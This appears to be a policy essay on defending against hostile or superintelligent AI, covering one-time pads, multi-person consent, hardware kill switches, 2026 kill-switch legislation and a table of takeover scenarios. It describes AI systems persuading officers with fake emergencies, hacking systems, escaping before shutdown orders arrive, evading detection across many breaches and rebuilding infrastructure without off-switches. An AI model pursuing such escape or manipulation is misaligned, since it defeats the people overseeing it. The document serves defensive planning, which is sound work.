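Some defences might hold however intelligent the attacker is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, propose basing security on tasks that are impossible for any mind. They draw on earlier RAND work by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon about the limits that physics, mathematics and information theory would place on a superintelligence.

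In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt stronger encryption. Their final defence is the one-time pad, which encrypts each message with a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused.

Suppose that Alice's message is a single digit, 1 for "shut down" or 0 for "wait", and that the key is the result of a coin toss that only she and Bob know, also written as 1 or 0. She sends 0 if the message and the key match, and 1 if they differ. If AIvan intercepts a 1, the message could be 1 with a key of 0, or 0 with a key of 1. Both keys were equally likely, so AIvan has learned nothing. The same holds for a message *M* of any length and its encrypted version *E*:

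P(*M* | *E*) = P(*M*)

The chance that Alice sent a particular message is the same before and after AIvan sees the encrypted text. A superintelligence might solve the hard mathematical problems that most other encryption relies on, but this method doesn't rely on one.

But AIvan could still steal the key, block the message or try to persuade Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that people are a weak point, but they note that persuasion can fail and that each attempt might expose the AI. Important actions could also require several people's consent. If five officers had to agree, each judged independently, and an AI had an even chance of persuading each one, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of persuading them all. But their judgements might not be independent, since one convincing fake emergency might fool all five.

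Gruetzemacher applies the same approach to machines. Robots could have hardware that stops them unless people regularly send a coded permission. Power stations could have manual shutdown switches that no software can override, and a restart could require two people. Such switches might have let the engineers in the lockout cut off the AIs, if the engineers could get past the drones to reach the switches.

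*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND proposal, points out that if people could stop any superintelligence at the moment it tried to do harm, they would be safe from misaligned AIs and also from criminals, hostile states and ambitious companies using obedient ones. Even AI that anyone could download would no longer threaten humanity's existence. But this would be very hard to achieve, because people would have to protect every power grid, laboratory, weapons system and factory that an AI could use, in every country, while the AI could look for the weakest.

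This objection is strongest when a single breach is enough, for example if one poorly guarded laboratory could make a deadly virus. Taking over a civilisation would probably require many breaches. If an AI needed 50, and each carried a 5 per cent chance of discovery, it would have only about an 8 per cent chance of staying hidden. A much more skilful AI, with a 0.1 per cent chance of discovery each time, would have a 95 per cent chance. Hardening therefore works best against AIs that still make mistakes. Hardening against a superintelligence would have to rely on barriers that don't weaken as the attacker improves, like the one-time pad, and nobody has yet shown how to build a whole economy around such barriers.

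Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to slow an attacker down and make it easier to detect, so that people have time to respond. They don't promise a perfect defence. The extra time helps only if somebody has the authority and the means to use it.

### What governments had in place by late 2026

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found that governments had no common framework for handling a loss of control, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. It also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

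Politicians took more interest the following summer, when AI agents got onto the internet and in at least one case coordinated there, as ABC News reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, two American congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (Scroxton, 2026). The act would make the leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, as Stan (2026) explains in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*.

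Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes a warning that superintelligences created in the United States would prevail anyway. This is a fair criticism of relying only on a national switch, which can't reach computers abroad, but a switch could still be useful if an AI started in Britain or rented computers there.

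The American proposals leave much undecided. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (October 2026) argued that it was still unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* described three more proposals, from California and Congress. None was yet law, and they relied on somebody being able to recognise an imminent catastrophe. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out that decision.

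A company's own switch would work best on models the company runs itself. It might not have stopped the AI in the Brown University example, where the developer had no control over the adapted version. An order from Washington would also take time to reach the right person, and a hostile AI might use that time to leave.

More ambitious laws may be slow to arrive. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of measure. The experts were not very optimistic about most of them and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. But the experts answered more than a year before the break-ins of 2026 came to light, so their pessimism may be out of date.

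### Limited and vastly superhuman AIs

How well these measures would work depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in the systems people rely on. Gruetzemacher uses these two factors to distinguish four kinds of hostile AI, and the evidence supports different measures for each.

| Hostile AI | Measures that could work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability, few locations | The developer or data centre switches it off | Somebody has to notice it |
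| Limited ability, many copies | Repeated searches, AI tools, slower networks | Copies on personal computers |
| High ability, few locations | Immediate shutdown of every site it might be using | It may escape before anyone has authority to act |
| High ability, deeply embedded | Shutting down power and factories, if people still control the switches | It expects the attempt, and people depend on the same systems |

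People have a good chance in the first case, which includes the incidents of 2026. In the second, they might have to live with a few surviving copies, as they do with computer viruses, but they could keep control of the world's main systems. The third may be the last in which ordinary measures would be enough against a highly capable AI. Preparation would also make the most difference in this case, because a government that knew where the chips were and had already decided who could give the order might act in time.

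In the fourth case, people who were prepared and united might still defeat an AI only somewhat more capable than they are, though they would suffer great hardship. None of the measures Vermeer studied would be reliable against a vastly superhuman AI. *Option control* examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent AI could stop a superintelligent AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If that hypothesis is right, people could win only with the help of an AI they could not overrule, and they would have to trust it to hand power back.

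The main alternative to that hypothesis relies on physical limits. A vastly superhuman AI could not read a message protected by a one-time pad, or run a computer without electricity. But it could rebuild power stations without their manual switches, and make robots that worked without anyone's permission. These barriers could therefore stop a superintelligence only while people controlled the places where they had installed them, and people would lose that control in a complete takeover.
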